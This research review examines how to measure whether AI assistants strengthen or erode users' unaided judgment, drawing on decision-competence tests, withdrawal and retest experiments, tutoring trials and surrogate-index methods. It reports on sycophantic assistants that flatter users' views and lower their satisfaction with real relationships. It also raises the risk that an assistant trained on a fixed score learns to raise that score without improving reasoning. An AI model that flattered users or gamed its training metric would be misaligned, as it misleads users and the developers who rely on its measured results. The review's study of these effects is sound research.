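News discernment tasks take minutes instead of months. People see a mixture of true and false headlines and rate how accurate each one seems. The score is the average rating of the true headlines minus the average rating of the false ones. Suppose someone used to rate true headlines at 80 out of 100 and false ones at 40, and now rates them at 60 and 20. They believe both kinds less, but their score is still 40. They have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart, just as the medical students may have shifted a threshold. On a test made up only of false headlines, this would look like progress. Headlines also date quickly, and someone may recognise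 a true one because they heard the story on the radio, which takes no reasoning.

Adult Decision-Making Competence, or A-DMC, tests whether people follow standard principles of good decision-making. *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, an entry in the UBC Sauder business school's catalogue of such measures, gives sample questions. In one, a pesticide threatens 1,200 animals, and people choose between saving 600 for certain and a 75% chance of saving 800. Other questions describe the same kind of choice in terms of losses, and people do well if the wording doesn't affect their answers. In another question, people say whether they would keep eating a large dessert they had paid for after finding that they are full. The money is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision.

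The A-DMC also includes a calibration task. People mark statements such as "Alcohol causes dehydration" as true or false and give their confidence in each answer. The score depends on the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, so someone who averages 60% confidence and gets 60% right earns full marks, as does someone at 80% on both, though their Brier scores differ. Researchers who want to know whether an assistant has taught people anything would need to report accuracy alongside this calibration score.

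Longer tests are much more reliable. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who do well on one question in a task tend to do well on the others. Alpha was only 0.19 and 0.30 in two groups of 19-year-olds who answered five pairs of questions on wording. It rose to 0.62 and 0.70 with the adult version, which has fourteen pairs that are more similar to each other and have finer answer scales. For a two-question test of the dessert kind, alpha was close to zero. A short quiz at the end of a chat is therefore unlikely to give developers a reliable measure of judgment.

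Parker and colleagues also followed 146 people who took the youth version at 19 and the adult version at 30. Their scores at the two ages were correlated, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability. That suggests the tests measure something real. It might also mean that a few months with an assistant would barely affect what they measure, but the correlation shows only that people kept roughly the same rank, and everyone could have improved together. *Decision-making Competence in Older Adults* (del Missier, Hansson and colleagues, 2020) found that people aged 60 to 85 became slightly more sensitive to wording over five years but no worse at applying decision rules, so the test can detect slow change in at least one skill.

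Scores on the A-DMC overlap considerably with general intelligence, correlating at 0.61 with a standard test of abstract reasoning. Their link to real outcomes is modest, with a correlation of 0.29 with a questionnaire about how people's decisions have turned out in life.

The original Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, has only three questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five. The test shows whether people stop to check an answer that feels right, although scores also depend on skill with numbers. With three questions, there are only four possible scores, too few to detect a small change. The questions are also famous, and any user can ask an assistant to explain them. Later researchers found that repeated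 exposure affects the test's usefulness less than one might expect, because most people who get the question wrong don't discover their mistake.

Researchers usually measure reasoning dispositions by asking people to describe themselves. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, for instance, ask whether people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 13-item questionnaire about habits such as checking an AI's claims against other sources. In the last of its six studies, people who scored higher were better at judging whether a chatbot's statements were true, so the questionnaire reflects behaviour to some extent. But people may learn to describe themselves as careful before they become careful, so a developer would also want a behavioural test.

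Scores on a repeated test can be unreliable, and practice can change them. *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg?*, a review of decision-making tasks, cites a guideline that scores from two occasions should correlate above 0.75 for clinical use, and finds that few tasks, if any, meet it. Some tasks work only once, such as the Iowa Gambling Task, where players discover by trial and error which decks of cards lose money, and practice effects can last for years. A randomised comparison group largely solves the practice problem, because both groups benefit from having seen the test before.

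Low reliability is a smaller problem for evaluation than for training. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points across people and a reliability of 0.6. If one user takes it twice, random error alone can move their score by 15 points in either direction, so a developer can't tell whether the assistant helped that user, let alone which replies to reward. But by averaging over thousands of users, the developer can still detect a one-point difference between two groups.

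### One number, and who chooses the weights

Developers like single numbers because they can use them to rank versions of an assistant. To combine several measures into one number, they multiply each by a weight and add up the results. The weights determine the ranking when one version is better on some measures and worse on others, but make no difference when it is better on all of them.

Even a simple accuracy score implicitly weights different kinds of question, because someone has to choose the mix. In the unaided phase of Vicente and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the images with a correct answer were of the 40/60 type. On that mix, the published results imply error rates of about 6.5% for students who had used the AI and 1.8% for those who hadn't. If only 2% of the images had been of that type, the rates would have been about 0.5% and 2%. The two groups would have had equal error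 rates at around 7%. The same students, with the same habits, could therefore do better or worse than the control group depending on the mix of images.

Similar overall scores can hide differences in how groups perform on different kinds of case, as shown by a follow-up experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. Three groups of medical students, 221 in all, received an AI's advice alone, advice with the AI's confidence, or advice followed by feedback on each case. Later, without the AI, all three groups got 65% or 66% of cases right. On cases that depended on a diagnostic sign nobody had told them about, the feedback group got 56% right, compared with 48% and 46% for the other groups. On cases with familiar signs, it got 74% right, compared with 78% and 80%. Every case with the hidden sign was positive, so the feedback group may have learned to spot the sign or may just have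 become more likely to answer "positive".

For evaluation, the simplest answer is to keep the measures separate, so that a reader who cares most about calibration, for example, can look at that result. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest recording whether each quality rose, fell or changed too little to matter. They add that researchers need positive evidence before recording "no change", because a small study may have missed a change.

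Training is harder than evaluation because the algorithm needs a single score to maximise. Developers could maximise one measure and set minimum levels for the others, but someone still has to choose the levels. An assistant trained on any fixed formula may also learn to raise its score without improving users' reasoning.

Users have the best claim to decide which skills to keep. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that assistants shouldn't impose ready-made ones. That is a good reason for a company not to decide for everyone that they should be able to write their own speeches. But users can't choose well if they don't know what they are losing, and the students who had absorbed the most errors thought the AI especially helpful. De Jong raises the opposite worry, that experienced professionals may resent a system that assumes they need help to think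 critically, and asks whether the system, the employer or the professional should decide who gets that help.

Users' reasoning also matters to the people who rely on them. A patient has good reason to care whether a doctor can notice when the software's diagnosis is wrong, even if the doctor would rather not practise that skill. In medicine and aviation, regulators and professional bodies already decide which skills people must demonstrate, and they could also decide which judgments people must be able to make without AI. AI companies are badly placed to decide alone how much each skill should count, since they may profit when users come to depend on their products.

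A reasonable compromise would be to require that users stay minimally calibrated and able to catch the assistant's mistakes, and to let them decide which other skills to keep. People need those two abilities to make an informed choice about which skills to give up. For example, a navigator could forget how to navigate by the stars, but would still need to notice when the GPS showed the ship on land.

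## What longitudinal studies have measured and found

Researchers studying whether an assistant leaves people able to catch its mistakes have to compare its users with other people, or with the same users at an earlier date. People's judgment can change over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the second premise, that researchers can trace changes in later judgment to the assistant, depends on choosing the right comparison.

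### Taking the assistant away

In a withdrawal test, one group works with an assistant and another works without one. The researchers then remove the assistant and give both groups the same questions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people.

In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The control group had no help. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and the researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their results. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

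Much of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If both groups began with the same share of people who would have failed without help, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems and everyone else in the group did as well as the control group, the AI group would have averaged 56%, almost exactly the observed figure, even if using the AI had affected nobody.

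Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed their second experiment to avoid it. First, 667 people tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded those who got none right. Exclusions were nearly equal, at about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked examples they had already seen, which was removed when the AI group lost access to the AI. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a gap of six points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. The AI group skipped slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions and included 168 people after exclusions. Those who had used the AI got 76% right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the control group.

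Ten to fifteen minutes with an AI therefore lowered people's scores immediately afterwards, but the reason is less clear. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, and skipping could account for about half of the gap in both later experiments. Some people may have been able to solve the problems but unwilling to try.

The control group had also practised more. In the second experiment, they worked through 11 problems on their own and saw the correct answer after each mistake. One of the three final problems repeated one of those 11. The control group did about as well on the final problems as on the easier ones at the start, while people who had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower. These people may have lost no skill and only missed the practice that helped the control group cope with harder problems. Missed practice would slow down someone who is still learning,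 whereas lost skill would also affect people who had learned fractions long ago.

Results varied with how people said they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the 12% who ignored the AI solved 89%. These groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more willing to work.

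The main weakness of these withdrawal tests is their timing. Participants worked on the final problems moments after losing a tool that had made the earlier ones effortless, so working alone may simply have felt tedious by comparison. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Testing again a week later

A delayed retest addresses this by bringing people back after a break. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) used one with 211 undergraduates. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some students worked in a room where they could use any generative AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the others worked in a room where AI was forbidden. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About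 a week later, they came back for another test and a second essay on the same topic, again without AI.

The results were the opposite of those in the fraction experiments. Students who were allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, or about a third of a question. This equals 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student ahead of about one in ten of the others. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, about three quarters of the initial advantage. AI access also led to more rule-breaking on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

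The retest also helped separate what students had learned from what the AI had written. In the first session, the two groups' essays were similar in quality, and some included text from ChatGPT, so essay quality was a poor guide to what the students knew. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, the AI group wrote more clearly and stayed closer to the question.

Several differences could explain why AI helped here and hurt in the fraction experiments. The fraction solvers could get a finished answer to every problem from the AI, and they earned the same regardless of how well they did. The undergraduates earned more if they performed well, and they used AI more often to explain concepts (57%) than to draft text (31%). Students who were allowed to use AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information.

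Contractor and Reyes also used chat logs to separate the AI users who collaborated with the AI from those who had it do the work for them. The first group kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later. The second group wrote better essays while they had AI, but lost that advantage when they wrote without it. As in the fraction experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so nobody knows whether persuading the second group to ask for explanations would have helped them.

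Students who had been allowed to use AI also estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately on average, and the subgroups that gained most believed they had gained most. The medical students in Vicente and colleagues' experiment were much worse at this, since those who made more errors later rated the AI as more helpful. People can usually tell whether they remember a fact, but the medical students had no easy way to notice that their rule for diagnosis had shifted. Users' reports may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much they have learned but a poor guide to whether their judgment has changed.

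A retest after one session doesn't show what months of regular use would do. Contractor and Reyes also tested students on the topic they had studied, and someone who remembers more about gene editing is not necessarily better at judging a claim about vaccines.

### Following the same people for a month

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, did test people on new material, and they did so three times over four weeks. Designs of this kind, called panel studies, measure the same people repeatedly. At the start of each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot. This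 produced three results:

- Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy on that item by 21 percentage points on average.
- Accuracy on new items straight after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last.
- Accuracy at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the same four weeks. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no fall at all.

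The 6.8-point fall is a better guide to lasting effects than the 15.3-point fall. People judged the last items at the end of a session of about 40 minutes, when they may have been tired or still inclined to lean on the chatbot. They judged the first items of a later session after two weeks away from the chatbot. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how scores would have changed without the chatbot. Scores may have fallen because participants were less interested by the third session or because the later items were harder. A practice effect could also have raised the later scores and hidden part of a real decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would have helped identify the cause of the fall.

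In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships every day for five days. The assistant drew on personal information about some participants but not others. Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent, useful and close to them the assistant was. Most of the change in both groups came from repeated use, and personalisation had little effect. Without the group whose assistant wasn't personalised, the researchers could easily have attributed the change to personalisation.

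In Rani and colleagues' data, accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. This pattern suggests a loss of skill, because if people had only become more willing to answer "real", they should have got more of the real items right.

Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, leaving 67. Rani and colleagues compared each participant's scores with the same participant's earlier scores, so these losses can't by themselves explain the decline. But the findings apply only to people patient enough to finish the study.

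Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is a bigger problem when the study compares groups. For example, two groups of 100 people both average 60 on a test if half of each group scores 80 and half scores 40. If 20 low scorers then leave one group, its average rises to 65 even though nobody has learned anything. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out a misleading difference, because one group could lose low scorers while the other loses high scorers.

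The 21-point gain would probably be smaller for ordinary users, who would encounter errors that the study screened out. Before the study, Rani and colleagues tested their chatbot on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants discussed only items it had got right in this test.

The researchers also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to recognise false information. They describe 18 of the 67 as starting out sceptical and coming to trust it, and suggest that these participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. However, the decline is an average over the whole group, and the paper gives no separate scores for the 18. The sorting was also rough, since the paper uses one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence, and quotes some of the same remarks for each.

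Rani and colleagues examined which of the chatbot's tactics correlated with better judgment of fake items. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) and better alone afterwards (0.29). We would expect this pattern if the first premise is true, since the tactic seems unhelpful at the time but helps later. However, the researchers tested up to 21 tactics against three measures of accuracy, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. Their result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies only the guiding questions.

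### A correction that lasted

The chatbot in this study was modelled on one by Costello and colleagues, who had asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory. Their chatbot then answered those reasons with facts and alternative explanations. According to Rani and colleagues, belief in the theories fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence.

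This is some of the best evidence that a conversation with an AI can do lasting good. It is consistent with what Rani and colleagues found, since people can give up a false belief for good reasons without getting better at spotting the next one. The follow-up work is also somewhat reassuring, since people seem to have responded to evidence and not merely to a persuasive tone.

### Assigning people to different assistants

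A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant would learn most from a randomised exposure study. Researchers randomly assign people to different assistants for several weeks and give everyone the same surveys. Boredom, practice and events in the news should affect every group about equally, so any final difference between the groups probably comes from the assistants.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longitudinal study of 1,364 people in the United States. Participants in three of the four groups each had 12 conversations with an AI assistant over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group had a sycophantic assistant that affirmed their views, another had a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and a third had a challenging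 one that questioned their reasoning. The fourth group had no assistant and only answered the surveys at the start and end.

Of the outcomes measured, intellectual humility is the closest to judgment. After three weeks, it differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between people who used the sycophantic assistant and people who used the neutral one. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least over this period, but with roughly 340 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Humility is also a disposition rather than a skill, and the surveys did not test whether participants had become worse at judging who was at fault in a quarrel.

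Cheng and colleagues' experiments left open whether endorsement makes people complacent or criticism makes them reconsider. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant helps with this question. They had a model rewrite each neutral reply to remove any affirming language, so that it would not read as mild endorsement.

Their results suggest that much of the difference between the sycophantic and challenging assistants came from the challenging one's criticism. People with the sycophantic assistant felt surer of their views after each session than people with the challenging one, but no surer than people with a neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less able to see that person's side, than those who talked with a neutral one. These measures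 differ from Cheng and colleagues', so the question remains open. If criticism does explain much of the difference, an assistant that sometimes disagrees with people would help their judgment more than one that only stops flattering them.

Sycophancy did lower people's satisfaction with their real-life social interactions. Participants with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one. Those with the sycophantic assistant were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, although they spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome, so the result needs to be replicated. The difference is small, but rating single replies would not detect this kind of gradual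 change.

The comparison with people who had no assistant is weaker. They didn't talk or write about their problems between surveys, so any difference could come from 12 sessions of thinking about a dilemma rather than from the AI. Attrition also differed, as 15.7% of people in the AI groups did not complete every session, while 10% of those without an assistant did not complete the two surveys. Dropout did not differ significantly among the three AI groups. To account for missing answers, the researchers assumed that people who left would have answered much like those who stayed and had given similar responses before. That assumption would fail if, for example, people left because their assistant had upset them.

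In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. These participants weren't in the three-week study, so the results don't show whether the people who liked sycophancy most were also the most affected by it.

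First impressions like these can also be a poor guide to later approval. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make it act more like a friend or more coldly and formally. After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. A developer who trained on first-day ratings would have overestimated the appeal of such an assistant a month later.

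Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and returned a month later, which let them estimate the effect of repeated use. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly benefit people's emotional or social health. However, the researchers measured attachment and well-being, not reasoning.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, by contrast, people felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant as the weeks went by. Asking users later whether they approve of an assistant would therefore correct some first impressions but strengthen others, so it can't replace a test of judgment.

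### Longer trials in education

The longest experiments come from schools and universities, where researchers can use exams and grades as measures. Two trials from the 2025–26 school year led to opposite conclusions.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a study of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in some of their lessons over eight weeks, and the rest had their usual lessons. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, partly because the researchers assigned whole classes and so had only 48 units to compare. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more.

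*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a semester-long trial with 2,379 students at a large public university in the United States. The researchers randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer their students an AI tutor. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where the tutor was available. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Students offered the tutor also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

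The two AIs worked differently. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class discussed it afterwards. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and only 2% gave a direct solution. The American tutor answered directly by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that led students towards the answer, but only two instructors still had it on at the end of the semester.

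The trial in Sierra Leone compared ordinary lessons with a package of tablets, pair work, class discussion and Gemini, so its result can't be attributed to any one part. Google also has an interest in the result, although it registered its analysis plan in advance. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that guiding questions help and direct answers harm.

The American result has a more basic problem, which is that few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who were offered the tutor ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, it would have had to lower their grades by almost two standard deviations to lower the average across all courses by 0.29. That would take a typical student from the middle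 of the class to the bottom 3%, which a few short chats are very unlikely to do. The offer may instead have changed how instructors taught, or how students used other AI tools. With only 30 instructors, the stricter graders may also have ended up in the tutor group by chance. The negative result is therefore weak evidence of how AI tutoring affects the people who use it.

Other trials suggest that well-designed tutors can bring modest benefits. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from assistants that instructors set up for their own courses, including practice-problem coaches that withheld the final answer. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on mathematics practice in which students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake.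 The best result on a delayed test was a marginally significant gain when the AI was built into a system that required students to master each skill before moving on. A developer who measured only the next attempt would have overestimated how effective the help was.

*One Click Away* followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. Their scores rose slightly, by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

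For developers, the variation in an assistant's effects is as important as the average. The same assistant can help people who ask it for explanations and do little for those who ask it for finished work. The average may change with how people use the assistant or who uses it, so developers would need to record both.

### How long the studies lasted

The table lists the main results from the shortest study to the longest. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

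| Study | Duration | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, third experiment | About 13 minutes | 168 | Reading questions solved after losing the AI | −13 points compared with no AI |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | About 15 minutes | 585 | Fraction problems solved after losing the AI | −6 points compared with no AI |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 992 | Views of the assistant | Changed mainly with repeated use, not personalisation |
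| Contractor and Reyes | 1 session, retest after a week | 211 | Knowledge of one topic | +6.7 points at once, +5.1 a week later |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | Intellectual humility | 0.01 SD, sycophantic compared with neutral |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | Satisfaction with social life | −0.19 on a seven-point scale, same comparison |
| Rani and colleagues | 4 weeks | 67 | Spotting fake news alone, before using the AI | −6.8 points, possibly chance; no control group |
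| Rani and colleagues | 4 weeks | 67 | Spotting fake news alone, just after using the AI | −15.3 points; no control group |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | How engaging people found a friendlier AI | Lead over a colder AI fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Google and Fab AI | 8 weeks | 1,763 | Mathematics test | +0.26 SD |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 1 semester | 2,379 | Course grades | −0.29 SD overall, −0.37 SD within the same course |
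| *One Click Away* | 2 years | 18 schools | Mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per school year |

All the studies that ran for longer than a month measured mathematics scores or course grades. Only Rani and colleagues repeatedly tested how well people judged new claims without help, but they followed 67 people for four weeks without a control group. None of these studies combined a test of unaided judgment, a randomised comparison and a period of more than a month, although each is feasible on its own.

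Another limitation is that the studies by Contractor and Reyes, Rani and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and the American university all used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer assistants are right more often, which makes relying on them safer but gives users less practice in catching mistakes. Nobody can tell from the older results which effect matters more.

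## Early measures that stand in for later ones

A six-month trial measuring how well users judge things without the assistant could easily be out of date before it ended, because users may have moved to a newer version by then. Anyone who can't wait that long needs a proxy, an early measure that stands in for the follow-up outcome. It could be a short test at the end of a chat, the share of problems that users attempt before asking for help, or a score that another model gives the transcript.

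Medical researchers have the same difficulty. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure whether tumours shrink instead. This gives a result sooner, but a drug can shrink tumours and still shorten lives, for instance by damaging the heart.

### What makes a proxy valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for such stand-ins in 1989. Let W be the treatment, S the proxy and Y the later outcome. The proxy is valid if

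P(Y given S and W) = P(Y given S).

For a proxy to stand in for a later outcome, knowing which treatment someone had must not help researchers predict the outcome once they know that person's proxy score. With assistants, two users with the same score today should on average have equally good judgment in three months, whichever version of the assistant they used. Researchers can also hold constant anything they measured before the treatment, such as age or an earlier test score.

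The condition normally holds only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the proxy and nothing unmeasured influences both the proxy and the outcome. A strong correlation doesn't guarantee either. People who write long, careful messages to an assistant may well show better judgment months later, because careful people do both. An assistant that got everyone to write longer messages wouldn't make them careful by doing so.

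### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn Prentice's condition into a procedure that can combine several proxies. It uses two groups of people. The first takes part in an experiment, where researchers randomly assign versions of an assistant and measure the proxies, but don't wait for the outcome. The second group comes from older records that contain both the proxies and the later outcome. Researchers needn't know which version those people used. The procedure has three steps:

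1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the proxies.
2. Use that model to predict a later outcome for everyone in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for one version from the average for the other.

If the model is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each proxy by that proxy's slope in the older records and adding the results. Suppose each extra point on a short reasoning test predicts 0.5 points of later judgment, and each extra percentage point of problems attempted alone predicts 0.1. A new version that raises the test score by 2 points and lowers solo attempts by 4 percentage points then has an estimated effect of 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = +0.6 points on later judgment. The slopes come from data, so nobody has to guess how much each proxy matters.

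The procedure needs Prentice's condition and a fair comparison between the versions, which random assignment provides. It also needs comparability, meaning that the proxies predict the outcome the same way in both groups. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone. Checking them requires at least one experiment that records the treatment, the proxies and the outcome for the same people.

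Athey and colleagues had such data from GAIN, a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s that researchers had followed for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. They set this result aside and tried to estimate it from Riverside's early figures and the records of three other sites. The table compares their index with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

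| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The simpler method gave nearly twice the true effect after six quarters, because the benefits were largest early and then faded. The index was close to the true effect after six quarters but far too low after one. The index also depended heavily on Prentice's condition. Without that assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

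This was also a favourable case for a proxy, because early and later employment are the same kind of thing, and so are much more alike than a transcript score and a person's judgment three months later.

### A proxy that points the wrong way

Imagine that a developer tests a reply style that lays out every argument in tidy steps. The proxy is how well users can explain the answer at the end of the chat, and the outcome is their unaided judgment three months later. Both are in standard deviations. The style raises the proxy by 0.5, and in older records each unit of the proxy goes with 0.2 units of later judgment. The surrogate index is therefore

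0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1.

But users of this style also get less practice at organising an argument themselves, and the end-of-chat explanation doesn't capture that. Suppose the lost practice lowers later judgment by 0.3. The true effect is

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2.

The developer would release a style that leaves people worse off. A larger sample would make the estimate of +0.1 more precise but wouldn't correct it. The developer could find the missing 0.3 by running one experiment to the end and comparing users who had the same proxy score but different styles. Athey and colleagues ran this kind of check in Riverside. With one quarter of data, people in the programme still did clearly better than their proxies predicted, but with six quarters the difference almost disappeared.

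Statisticians call this kind of wrong sign the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way it can arise. A company makes a change that strongly increases engagement among customers who would have stayed anyway and slightly reduces it among those close to leaving. Average engagement rises even though more customers leave.

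A reasoning test could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose 80 of 100 users already reason carefully, and they gain one point on the test but their later judgment doesn't change. The other 20 lose half a point on both the test and later judgment. The average test score rises by 0.7, while average later judgment falls by 0.1. Reporting results separately for weaker and stronger users would reveal the harm, if the developer thought to divide them that way.

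Using several proxies reduces the risk that any one of them will mislead. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks alone would overstate its sales. Measuring time spent on the shop's website as well would help correct the estimate. Similarly, teaching to the test is harder with several different reasoning tests than with one.

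### Good results before bad ones

The easiest proxy to collect is how well people perform while they have the assistant. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to show how this measure can look good while later performance gets worse.

The model follows a learner who faces many similar tasks. It tracks the learner's skill s and the share of tasks d that the learner delegates to an AI, both between 0 and 1. The AI has a fixed skill a. The average error is (1 − s)² on tasks the learner does alone and (1 − a)² on tasks the AI does. Skill and delegation then change over time:

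rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − Δds]

rate of change of d = κd(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, skill grows when learners do tasks alone and fades when they delegate them, with Δ setting how fast it fades. In the second, learners delegate more whenever the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and κ sets how fast they adjust.

If d never changed, every learner would settle at a single level of skill. Once people adjust their delegation to the results they see, there are two stable outcomes. Some learners become fully skilled and stop delegating, and others end up delegating everything and lose their skill.

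Small differences at the start can decide which outcome a learner reaches. Suppose an AI has skill 0.5, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3, and two learners both start with skill 0.4. The first delegates 20% of tasks and the second 30%. The equations imply that the first learner overtakes the AI and stops using it, while the second eventually depends on it completely. Yet at the outset the second learner has the lower average error, 0.327 compared with 0.338 for the first and 0.36 for someone of equal skill who works alone. By the time the person working alone matches the AI's skill, their error has fallen to 0.25, while the second learner's is still about 0.30.

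Huang and Vishnoi prove that everyone who starts less skilled than the AI eventually reaches a point after which they do worse than if they had never used it. In their simulations, this point can come much later when the AI is better. A better AI also leads more learners to lose their skill. So in this model, a fixed-length trial becomes less informative as assistants improve.

The proof relies on the assumption that practice eventually makes everyone perfect, so a person working alone is bound to overtake the AI. If people's skill levels off below the AI's, those who delegate may never fall behind on assisted work, though they could still lose the ability to work alone. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, and they don't fit it to data on real people. They tried several variations, including one in which learners also pick up something from the AI's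 work. The worse outcome is still possible in that version, but it leaves learners with some skill.

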